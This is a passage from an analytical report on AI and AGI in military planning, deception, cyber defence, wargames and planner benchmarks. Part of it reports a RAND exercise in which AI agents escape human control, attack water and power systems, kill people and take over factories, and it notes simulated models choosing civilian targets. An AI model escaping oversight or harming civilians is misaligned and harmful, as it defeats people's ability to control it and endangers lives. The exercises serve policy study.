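But if all ten routes depend on one AI component, such as a model that interprets every message, and that component works 90 percent of the time, the chain's chance of success falls from 95 percent to 86 percent (0.95 × 0.9). Adding a third route to every link would not raise it above 90 percent, because every route fails when the shared component does. A force run by many copies of one AGI could have this problem throughout. A later section covers shared failures in teams of AI agents.

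An enemy would have good reason to look for the shared component. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, warns that attacks on military AI will have greater consequences as forces rely on it more. Using several different models would reduce the danger, provided they had not all learned the same mistakes from the same data.

RAND's analysts are fairly optimistic about cyber defence. Attackers have an advantage today because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect millions of lines of code, but the analysts argue that AI could help developers remove flaws before anyone installs the software.

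In a rough model, AI helps defenders only if it cuts the number of flaws in a network by a larger factor than it raises an attacker's chance of finding each one. Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker has a 0.1 percent chance of finding any particular one in a month. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If AI removes nine-tenths of the flaws, that chance falls to less than 10 percent. If AI also makes the attacker ten times as likely to find each remaining flaw, it returns to about 63 percent.

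Defenders' one real advantage is that they can search their own software for flaws before attackers see it. This works best for new software, but militaries keep ships and aircraft for decades, and some of the code on them is as old as the hardware. That may be why RAND expects the gain in the long term. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of arguments on both sides, considers whether anyone could control access to the most advanced AI systems. Defenders who had them first could repair their networks before attackers caught up.

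RAND's analysts also concede that attackers will always get into some networks, and that an AI defending a network is itself a new target. Someone who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to everything it watches. In the kill-chain example, the monitor would be one more component that all ten routes share.

### Hiding and finding

Many military writers have expected better sensors to make hiding impossible. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose, head of strategy at the defence company Anduril, describing a world becoming "one giant sensor". RAND's analysts disagree, because they expect AI to help not only finders combine data faster but also hiders run what the analysts call "fog of war machines".

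A fog of war machine is software that plans deception continuously. It might direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops while no satellite is overhead. It might also let the enemy see some real units if that would add to the confusion. The aim is to give the enemy so many plausible pictures of the battlefield that none is a good basis for action.

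Geist and Blumenthal (2019) described such machines in *Military Deception* before the 2026 report did. Edward Geist is also one of that report's seven analysts, so the two sources do not independently support the idea. The 2019 article notes that deception has usually been unsystematic. British planners in the Second World War convinced Germany to expect the main invasion of France at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy, but they worked informally. Commanders have often avoided deception because it uses resources that could go into fighting, and because a trick that the enemy sees through is worse than none.

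Geist and Blumenthal proposed adapting generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and each learns from the other. The technique could produce false radar or heat signatures, or scenes so odd that neither people nor machines can interpret them. The hider has an advantage because it can measure its own tanks and radios in detail, while its enemy has to learn what they look like from scattered and possibly faked observations. According to Opinio Juris, generative AI was already being used to spoof text and audio communications by July 2026.

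In 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to destroy a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft (Singer, 2025, *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*). The operation shows that a careful plan can still defeat modern surveillance, though a finder with AGI might have noticed something odd about the trucks.

#### What NP-hardness does and does not limit

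RAND's analysts give a mathematical reason to think that deception would remain possible even with superintelligence. To see a battlefield, a force has to combine reports from many sensors and decide which ones refer to the same object. This problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

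Suppose three sensors each report ten vehicles. A fusion program has to match the first sensor's reports with the second's and the third's. There are 10! × 10!, or about 13 trillion, ways to do this. Known algorithms find the best match quickly for two sensors, but no known algorithm does so quickly in every case for three or more.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Ten vehicles several kilometres apart are easy to match, since nearly all of the 13 trillion combinations are clearly wrong. A commander also doesn't need the best possible answer. A picture that places 95 of 100 tanks correctly is good enough for most purposes, and approximate methods may find one in seconds. Likewise, in planning, assigning weapons to targets can be NP-hard, but a plan 1 percent worse than the best one will rarely cause a defeat.

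The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed but unproven conjecture about how hard such problems are, has also turned out to be false. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with its size. In October 2026, nine months after RAND's report, OpenAI released an AI system's refutation with a machine-checked proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm its own AI model had found. These results do not make NP-hard problems easy, because the number of steps can still be very large even though it now grows more slowly than any exponential. It is also unclear how much the new methods would help with sensor data. Whether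 a truly fast method exists, the question known as P versus NP, is still open, and it would be unwise to base a defence policy on the answer.

A hider can still exploit hard problems by creating them deliberately. Geist and Blumenthal argue that deception software might look for situations in which the enemy's approximate methods go wrong. This is a real danger, but the hider needs to know something about those methods, and computing the best deception is also difficult.

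#### Missing information

Missing information is a stronger limit on the finder. Suppose a desert contains one real missile launcher and nine decoys that look, sound and radiate exactly like it. To the finder, each of the ten objects has a one in ten chance of being the real launcher. No amount of intelligence can improve on these odds, even if P equals NP, because the launcher and the decoys produce the same observations.

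In practice decoys are imperfect, so a sensor might flag 90 percent of real launchers and only 10 percent of decoys. With one launcher and nine decoys, it raises on average 0.9 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones, so half of the alarms are real. If the hider puts out 99 decoys, the false alarms rise to 9.9, and only one alarm in twelve is real. The sensor is as accurate as before, but its owner now has to fire about twelve missiles for each real launcher it flags or find another way to tell launchers from decoys.

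An intelligent finder would look for another way to tell real launchers from decoys. Real launchers need fuel, crews and maintenance, so a vehicle that no truck ever visits is probably a decoy. The hider would then have to fake the visits too, which makes each decoy more expensive. Greater intelligence could help the finder a great deal by extracting more from data that people overlook, but it would stop helping once real and false targets no longer differed in anything the finder can observe.

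Assumptions are another weakness. Geist and Blumenthal point out that any method of combining data relies on assumptions, and that wrong assumptions will mislead even a superintelligent AI. A system that assumes launchers travel in pairs will keep missing one that travels alone. A very capable system might notice and correct the error, but only if it sees evidence against the assumption, and the side hiding the launchers controls much of what the system sees.

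### Why RAND expects mission command to persist

RAND's analysts expect forces to keep mission command even if AI could plan brilliantly, rather than have a single AI general direct every unit or let autonomous swarms each decide for themselves. They think the main constraint is information, not the ability to think. Units at the front and headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI would make both cleverer without giving them the same knowledge.

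Suppose ten swarms face ten targets. If each swarm independently picks a target at random, some will pick the same target, and on average about 35 percent of the targets will escape attack (0.9¹⁰). A headquarters could avoid this by assigning each swarm a different target. But if three targets have moved since its last report, three of the attacks will hit empty ground. Under mission command, headquarters would instead assign each swarm an area, and the swarm would find the targets in it. This covers all ten targets as long as none has left its area.

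AI could still change the balance between the two levels. Ten swarms with the same software could avoid choosing the same target without communicating, for example by a rule that the first swarm takes the northernmost target, the second takes the next, and so on. That would make local control more attractive. The rule fails when the swarms detect different targets, as they often would if the enemy used decoys.

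If a fast, reliable network let every unit instantly share everything it saw, a central AI could do at least as well as the units. RAND's conclusion therefore depends on communications being slow, limited or damaged. That is a safe assumption in a war between systems, since each side plans to attack the other's links. Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) describes a forecast in another RAND report that a Chinese military that fully adopted mission command would decide faster and cope better with degraded communications.

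AI might also improve communication between levels of command. In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) treat the difference in knowledge between levels as a defining feature of mission command rather than a defect. In their scheme, software condenses field data for commanders and distils short guidance for the units below them. This saves bandwidth, but a person or the software has to choose what to leave out. A detail that looks trivial to the unit reporting it may be what headquarters needs to recognize a deception.

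Central control does not always help, even in simple games. *The Division of Assets in Multiagent Systems* (2021) describes a Blotto game in which two allied players share 36 units against an enemy with 50. In a numerical test, the allies did not always do better when a single player controlled more of their force. This result comes from one approximate example, and the same paper identifies a broad class of games in which more central control does help. Still, the example is a reason to test command arrangements for a particular force instead of assuming that one brilliant planner is best.

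RAND's argument is about knowledge, but mission command also depends on shared purpose. Local knowledge helps an AI swarm choose how to take a bridge, but the swarm might still destroy the bridge if the commander forgot to say it was needed for the advance.

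## Wargames with human players

The mathematical models leave out how people behave. In a wargame people make the decisions, so the game can show what officers do when they are hurried or confused, or when they receive a plan from software. But nobody can put a real AGI into a wargame, so the designers have to invent one and set rules for how fast it plans, what it can see and how often it is wrong.

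When a wargame's rules assume that AI gives a team an advantage, a win for that team partly reflects the assumption. If the rules let a team with AI give two orders a turn while its opponent gives one, and the AI team wins, the game has shown that extra orders are valuable under those rules, but not that AI would supply them in a war. The players' choices are better evidence because the designers don't write them in advance, but only if the organizers let the players choose freely, which the organizers of Millennium Challenge did not do.

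### Mosaic forces and the Controller

Clark and colleagues tested mosaic warfare in three games set around 2035. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians and helped the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo resist an overthrow. In the second, they confronted a regional power that was attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, set within a larger war across the Indian Ocean, they had to weaken an enemy complex of radars, missiles and air defences in Tanzania and Kenya.

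Two American teams played each scenario. The Traditional team had the force that the Pentagon's plans would produce and organized its planning much as a staff does today. The Mosaic team had a force of about the same total capability, with many small units. One group of its players set the strategy, and three other groups each planned with a third of the small units.

The Mosaic planners relied on a program called the Controller. Its designers explain in OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019) that it was "not a true AI" but a set of rules that imitated some features of one. Planners entered their tasks, the importance of each task, an estimate of the enemy's strength and the risk they would accept. The Controller rated each available unit by how well it suited these inputs, searched for good combinations and used a model based on Lanchester's equations to estimate how they would fight.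 It then offered three courses of action, each with a single score called a figure of merit. Planners who disliked all three could not write their own and had to change their orders and run the Controller again.

In the third game, the Mosaic team reached its objectives in two of the three phases and spent the last phase hunting for the remaining launchers and sensors. The Traditional team never reached its objectives. Both teams began by attacking across the whole region at once, but the Traditional team lost so many of its few expensive units that it had to switch to attacking one target at a time. The Mosaic team lost more units, but most were small or unmanned, and its total losses cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's.

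Clark and colleagues also counted how many different kill chains each group of units could form. At least three-quarters of the Mosaic groups could form more than three-quarters of the Traditional ones could. This follows almost directly from splitting the force into small units, as with the nine vessels and three destroyers described earlier. The count was meant to indicate how much a force would confuse an enemy, but these games had no enemy commander. The enemy followed a script, which referees sometimes adjusted. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend live opponents in future games.

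The Mosaic planners issued orders faster and more steadily because they regarded the Controller's plans as "85 percent solutions" that needed only adjustment. Software that drafts plans could plausibly have the same effect in a real headquarters. The games are weaker evidence of how much speed would matter in battle, because the designers set the value of speed in the rules. A team that took too long to choose a plan lost up to 40 percent of its effectiveness, and in a few cases a larger and better force lost because of this penalty. Under Lanchester's square law, a force whose lethality falls by 40 percent needs about 29 percent more units to be as strong as before (√(1/0.6) ≈ 1.29).

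The Mosaic team also carried out more actions at once, but it had more people to plan them. The gap narrowed in the third game, when returning players on the Traditional team let subordinate units work out their own tactics. Delegating this work required no new software and freed the team to think about the whole operation. As its losses mounted, the team went back to planning details, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time for a sixth.

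All three games assumed that engineers had solved the problems of supply, communications, machine control and autonomous vehicles. They therefore compare a finished mosaic force with a conventional one and can't show whether anyone could build a mosaic force.

The designers had prepared for a revolt against the Controller, but the players quickly accepted most of its plans, and some credited it with abilities it did not have. Players did question unusual combinations of units, asking which communications a plan required, how the units would move and why each one was needed. But they also chose plans by the figure of merit, which Clark and colleagues say was not a true measure of a force's capability.

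Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that commanders can learn to trust such software. But the Controller was very simple, so this is at least as good evidence that commanders trust software too easily. An AGI might deserve much more trust, but officers who overestimate a crude program may also fail to notice when a sophisticated one is wrong.

### Games at Marine Corps University

DARPA ran two more series of wargames with Marine Corps University and an Army Reserve command. People also played the enemy in these games. Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019) described the results in an article for War on the Rocks. Paschkewitz was a DARPA manager who had overseen the study by Clark and colleagues, so the article is partly a sponsor's account of its own concept.

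In each of the 12 battles in the first series, an American force, outnumbered five to one, had to delay an enemy brigade until help arrived. In the first six, the defenders had a Marine battalion with a few aircraft. In the other six, they had a mosaic force of comparable combat power, half of it unmanned. The mosaic players used their drones much as steppe armies once used horse archers, circling the enemy and attacking in pulses. Each time, the enemy lost key equipment and split into smaller groups that the defenders could defeat separately.

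The players settled on similar tactics even though different people played each battle, but students at one university may have compared notes. The article doesn't report how long either force delayed the enemy or what losses it suffered. Six battles with each force could reveal only a large difference between them. Suppose the mosaic force had succeeded in five of its six battles and the conventional force in two. If the type of force made no difference, chance would still divide the seven successes at least that favourably for the mosaic force about 12 percent of the time.

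The other series was a tournament of 30 one-hour battles in a city. Teams of two to five officers commanded either a light infantry company or a motorized enemy company supported by irregular fighters, and raced to seize key ground. They had drones, jammers and prototype planning software. Controlling the drones while keeping track of radio signals, including their own, overwhelmed most players. Teams that made little use of the new equipment fell back on conventional tactics and suffered heavy losses fighting for buildings.

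The successful teams moved quickly, usually along only two routes, and jammed the enemy's artillery. They usually included someone trained in electronic warfare or communications. The most effective deception was to copy the radio traffic of a team's own headquarters so that the enemy couldn't tell which headquarters was real. Other decoys failed because they relied on enemy players understanding the signals and reporting them accurately. An AGI that planned elaborate deceptions could have the same difficulty with an unsophisticated enemy.

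A handful of officers in the tournament could not coordinate many drones, which is a good reason to want software that can. The result also suggests that adding drones before such software works well could make a small unit worse at fighting.

### Three designs for an AI-enabled staff

Jensen later led a CSIS study, *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), that compared three designs for organizing a whole staff around AI agents. Each design had fewer people than a traditional staff.

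| Design | How it works | Main weakness | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Small sections for intelligence, supply and other functions each work with their own agent, and the agents exchange results | Broken links between agents, or sections with conflicting priorities | 3.59 |
| Relational | Competing teams of agents each write a whole plan, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, chooses | Reliance on a few highly trained people, whom an enemy could target | 3.90 |
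| Adaptive | People and agents keep revising plans as new information arrives | Delays while agents wait for updates, and too many options for people to review | 4.39 |

Suppose a commander wants to defend a ridge and a river. In the Relational design, one team of agents might plan that defence while another planned a surprise attack to disrupt the enemy first. In the Adaptive design, officers would draft the defence with a planning agent that draws on doctrine and historical cases. Operations agents would check the draft against the units' readiness and supplies and the enemy's likely routes, then send back corrections. The commander would then choose from the revised options and could ask the staff to repeat the process.

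The researchers considered how each staff would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing. Jensen explained in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that the blockade and landing would be aimed at Taiwan. The Adaptive design ranked first because its constant feedback seemed best suited to a staff that must reorganize under jamming and cyberattack.

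The scores in the table come from three AI systems, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which the researchers repeatedly asked how each design would perform. No staffs fought the campaigns. People took part through three workshops, in which groups of about ten experienced officers discussed what the AI systems had written. Jensen's statement in Defense One that the Adaptive design "outperformed alternatives in each case" is therefore easy to misread, because it means that the AI systems preferred a description of that design.

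Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the differences between the scores are statistically significant. This shows that the AI systems' preference was consistent, but not that it was correct. Asking the same systems more times could make even a slight preference significant. The three systems may also have learned from many of the same texts, including ones that praise adaptability. The averages cover only the new designs, so they don't support the study's further claim that smaller staffs produce good options faster than traditional ones.

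The weaknesses that the AI systems and officers identified are more useful, because a military could test for them. For example, it could cut the links between agents halfway through an exercise, or remove the switcher and measure how long the staff took to recover. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend years of experiments in which different staffs face the same threats. CSIS discloses that the Pentagon's AI office supported the study. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

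### Officers using a real AI

Officers at the U.S. Army War College have used a real AI in wargames. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), an article in Military Strategy Magazine, describes two events from July 2025. The AI was Donovan, a Scale AI system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

One game was about the U.S. Army's command in the Pacific. Because of earlier experiments, the organizers discouraged the team from using AI at the start. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players realized this thirty minutes into the game, yet one still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change the plan and nearly lost.

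Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this partly to anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to shape later thinking. Starting without AI did not protect the team from this tendency. The team might have done better if the organizers had required it to finish its own plan before consulting the AI, or to check the AI's plan against a list of available resources.

In the other event, trainee Army strategists wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. A facilitator noticed that they had left out Taiwan, and Donovan had not mentioned it either. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean making useful inferences about a situation without precedent. The exercise is poor evidence for a general limit, because the students missed Taiwan too, and neither the scenario nor their papers had mentioned it. It does show that a team can't count on an AI to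 notice what the team has overlooked. The students' final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first one, so they had not simply copied it.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models of late 2026, so its failure to check resources is weak evidence of how an AGI would plan. The player's deference may be a more lasting problem. As a system makes fewer mistakes, officers have less reason to check it and less practice in finding the mistakes that remain.

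### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has run hundreds of simulations to explore crises that an AGI might cause and the decisions officials would face. In a typical exercise, players act as the president's senior national security advisers and respond to a crisis in two turns over two hours.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, someone takes over vehicles, drones and robots and attacks water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president without knowing who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four runs with 50 players in total. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and one run had a single official. Most of the others were researchers, so the results are better evidence of how informed people reason than of what a government would do.

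The players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China.
- If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

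The United States could hardly mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. A wrong guess about who was responsible could therefore bring the country close to war with a government whose help it needed. The players did find some measures that made sense regardless, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

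Players responded differently to different kinds of uncertainty. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, used CSIS's own games about destructive cyberattacks to study American decisions. It found that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind an attack. In Robot Insurgency, however, players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. A real crisis would probably involve both kinds of uncertainty, and neither set of games shows which would have the greater effect.

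In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and taken over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in all four runs wanted to strike back, but they didn't know which options would work. These ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

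Players also found that they had no quick way to analyse an AI system or trace its owner, and that much of the necessary expertise was in private companies. They could not shut down selected machines without the manufacturers' help, and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They wanted backup systems, a plan written before the crisis and a channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to organize a response. Some players thought that citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that citizens would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

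Many players thought that an effective response to the agents might be nearly impossible. This conclusion follows largely from the designers' decision to spread the agents around the world before the second turn began. The list of missing capabilities depends less on what the designers assumed about AI. For example, a government can find out now whether it could shut down a particular kind of robot, and the answer would also matter in an ordinary cyberattack. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning the scenario with players who can quickly trace the attack, to help show how much that ability changes their decisions.

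*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers in a crisis involving AI. They had a similar problem with expertise and depended on what the AI's developer chose to tell them.

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players wanted a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a major advantage. The game could not show whether these players were right, but it suggests that the belief alone could make a crisis more dangerous.

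### A cyber contest with a real AI opponent

Girven, who writes about the series for RAND, also lists a scenario called Cyber Surprise, in which China suddenly gains an advantage in cyberwarfare. In July 2026, CSIS explored a related danger in a game that used a real AI agent instead of an imagined one. *Red Kraken* describes how members of Congress played the United States against an agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set in 2027, when China was effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks to delay American forces.

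The wargame resembled a Colonel Blotto game. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first of three moves, the Americans spread their defences widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. The Americans then protected the main transport sites, so the agent added attacks on logistics software and the companies that connect shippers with the government. In the last move, it attacked undefended AI systems for planning shipments, trying to corrupt the data people would use to make decisions.

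The agent adapted sensibly, but it apparently had the large advantage of choosing its attacks after the Americans had placed their defences. If the defenders have 30 tokens for ten targets, at least one target must have three or fewer, and an attacker who can see the tokens needs only six to win it. A very simple program could find and attack that target. Running the game again under the same rules, once with such a program in the agent's place and once with a human expert, would show how much the AI had contributed.

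## Experiments with AI planners and the officers who check them

Experiments can show more clearly than wargames what an AI adds, because researchers can give the same problems to people with the AI, people without it, and the AI alone. Published experiments on military planning rarely test all three. Some compare a machine's plans with officers' plans, but many only compare machines with one another. Other researchers study the people who would check the plans. Their results matter just as much, because a planner that rarely makes mistakes can still cause a disaster if nobody notices one.

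### How a language-model planner works

A language model produces text, so a planner built on one needs facts, instructions and some way to find out whether its plans would work. COA-GPT, the U.S. Army's experimental planner, is an early example. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe how it works:

1. The software gives the model short extracts from doctrine, such as descriptions of a flank attack and a mobile defence, and a list of the orders it may issue.
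2. The commander supplies the mission, the terrain and the type and position of every unit. One version also receives an image of the map.
3. The model writes several candidate plans, each with a name, a short explanation and an order for each unit. The commander picks one and comments on it in ordinary language, and the model revises it.
4. When the commander approves the plan, a simulator plays out the battle several times and reports the score and the losses.

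A later design, *IFPV* (2026), also feeds the simulator's scores back into the planning software, so that a plan's failures can shape the next attempt.

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. Enemy ground units took up fixed positions, and enemy aircraft flew a fixed patrol. COA-GPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without extra training and wrote its plans in seconds, while an earlier AI method had needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn the same scenario.

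The researchers generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without a commander's comments, the text-only version outscored the earlier AI methods on average. With comments, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score over 15 plays of the scenario. These scores do not compare planning alone, because the expert steered the units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT's units followed their first order until the end.

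COA-GPT also lost more units than the earlier methods, and the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more because it could not adjust its orders during the battle. The ten-point scoring rule described earlier penalized such losses lightly, since a unit that crossed a bridge and was then destroyed scored the same as one that never moved.

The test provides limited evidence about human guidance. The researchers wrote two comments in advance and applied them to every plan. One told COA-GPT to send only the scout to a certain bridge and to split most of the other units into two groups to target the enemy's artillery, which is already most of a plan. COA-GPT could follow such instructions, but some of the improvement came from the tactics the researchers wrote into them.

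### The Air Force's planning sprints

The U.S. Air Force has compared AI planners with people more directly. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams have a week or two to build a tool for one step of managing an air battle. Military operators then work on simulated problems with and without the tools. Most of the published results come from Air Force press releases, which are partly meant to promote the programme.

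Five teams took part in the first round, in April 2025. Their tools worked out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as a target to attack or a unit to resupply. Decisions took a seventh of the time with the tools, as Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people did, with about the same error rate. The operators always worked without the tools first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though probably not all of a sevenfold speedup. Giving half of them the tools first would have shown how much practice contributed.

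In the second round, seven teams built tools to choose the best weapon for a target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools were about as accurate as people and answered in less than ten seconds. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the Air Force's battle management programme, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while a human staff took 16 minutes to write three, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted his caution with the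 enthusiastic press release of a few days earlier.

By Claude's figures, the machines were 400 times as fast as people, taking 0.8 seconds per plan rather than 320. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the advantage at 16 times, as Collins (2026) reported in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. Neither figure appears to include the time needed to check the machines' work. The machines produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 for each problem. Only 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, although the Air Force said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of the 300 solutions would be wrong, and an officer who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours to find them.

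The third round, in September 2025, produced the strongest published evidence that AI can outperform trained people at a planning task. American, Canadian and British operators wrote whole courses of action for problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. They typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools took less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable.

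Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, allowed only an hour and put the operators under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of information. People forgot much of it under pressure, while the best software retained it. But the company behind the winning tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so its software could use them. The operators might also have made fewer mistakes with a well-organized table of the same data.

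The 97 percent figure is for the best tool, and neither account gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans. Choosing the highest scorer favours tools that got lucky. If six tools each had a true rate of 85 percent workable plans, and evaluators checked 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93 percent. Luck of this size can't explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but a military should expect the winning tool to score somewhat lower next time. The simulation also could not fully include the weather, which had caused mistakes in the second round, so organizers manually announced effects such as closed airfields.

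Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. A larger experiment in May 2026 linked three of the steps. One tool identified what was on the battlefield, another matched it with available forces and a third wrote the plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, an air battle manager said the tools let a team finish five or six tasks in the 50 to 60 minutes that one task used to take. This is one officer's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* described the tools as "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, but only airmen and Space Force personnel had tried them.

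Another round followed in July 2026, according to a photograph in Henley's U.S. Air Force release, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The scenarios included sudden changes to the rules of engagement. Ohlund said in the release that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to a commander's work, but the answers are harder to score because evaluators may disagree about which plan is better. The release says the tools can free up operators' attention but gives no figures for speed or quality.

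### What planning benchmarks measure

A benchmark gives many models the same problems and scores the answers by fixed rules, so it is easy to repeat. But most military benchmarks don't show how a human staff would have done on the same problems.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines its problem before looking for solutions. Each of ten invented crises came with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. In one crisis, the United States protects Cuban civilians while secretly preparing for possible regime change. A good analysis must keep the two separate, because mixing them would support the accusation that the protection is a pretext for invasion.

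Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for the ten crises. Each critical requirement is worth nine points, and less important ones are worth five or two. A model also loses points for specific mistakes, such as treating an uncertain report as a fact:

score = (points earned − penalties) / points available

Suppose a crisis had ten critical requirements. A model that met six of them would earn 54 of 90 points and score 0.6. If it also made two critical mistakes, at nine points each, its score would fall to 0.4.

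The best model got 62 percent of the items right and scored 0.57. Models met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when they had to infer it. At least 60 percent of the failures were omissions. The models also made about four listed mistakes per analysis. One model's content filter cut off nearly all its analyses of two crises, which would be a serious problem for a staff that relied on it.

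No human staff wrote analyses for comparison, so the results do not show that officers would do better. Another AI model graded the work. Its grades agreed with those of four military planners about as well as the planners' grades agreed with one another, which was only moderately. Lafuente-Mercado and most of the other authors work for Scale AI, which has little reason to make language models look bad, though it might benefit from showing that a single model needs a larger system around it.

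*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models did worse in difficult terrain and when one side was much stronger. Small models designed to run on portable equipment broke the law most often, in nearly 70 percent of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to fit on smaller computers. Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced the violations.

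These results matter for systemic warfare because an enemy would try to cut the links between a unit and its headquarters. The unit might then lose access to a large model in a distant data centre and have to plan with a small model and less information, just when the situation was most confused. Testing the best available model under good conditions would not show how well the unit could plan in those circumstances. Small models may improve quickly, but a force should test the planner that its soldiers would use after the links fail.

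Legal risk also differs between large language models. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models. All three chose some civilian targets, but Meta's LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per simulation and Google's Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the conflicts went on. These were general-purpose models without military training, and Drinkall did not compare them with officers. The results still show that a military's legal risk depends partly on which model it chooses. A later section covers how models escalate crises.

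Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, claim that a system trained specially on military doctrine won 62.3 percent of comparisons with human plans. There are good reasons to doubt this. They describe a collection of two billion tokens, or word fragments, but say that the system processed about two trillion in its first stage of training, which would require about a thousand passes through the collection. The same 47 strategists apparently prepared the training examples and judged the results, so they may have favoured plans that resembled their own.

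The tests of planners differ in what they used for comparison and in who judged the plans:

| Test | Compared with | Judged by |
|---|---|---|
| Goecks and Waytowich | One human expert and earlier AI methods | Game score |
| DASH | Operators without the tools | Air Force evaluators |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Other models | An AI model that experts had checked |
| Li and colleagues | Other models | Scoring rules for tactics and law |
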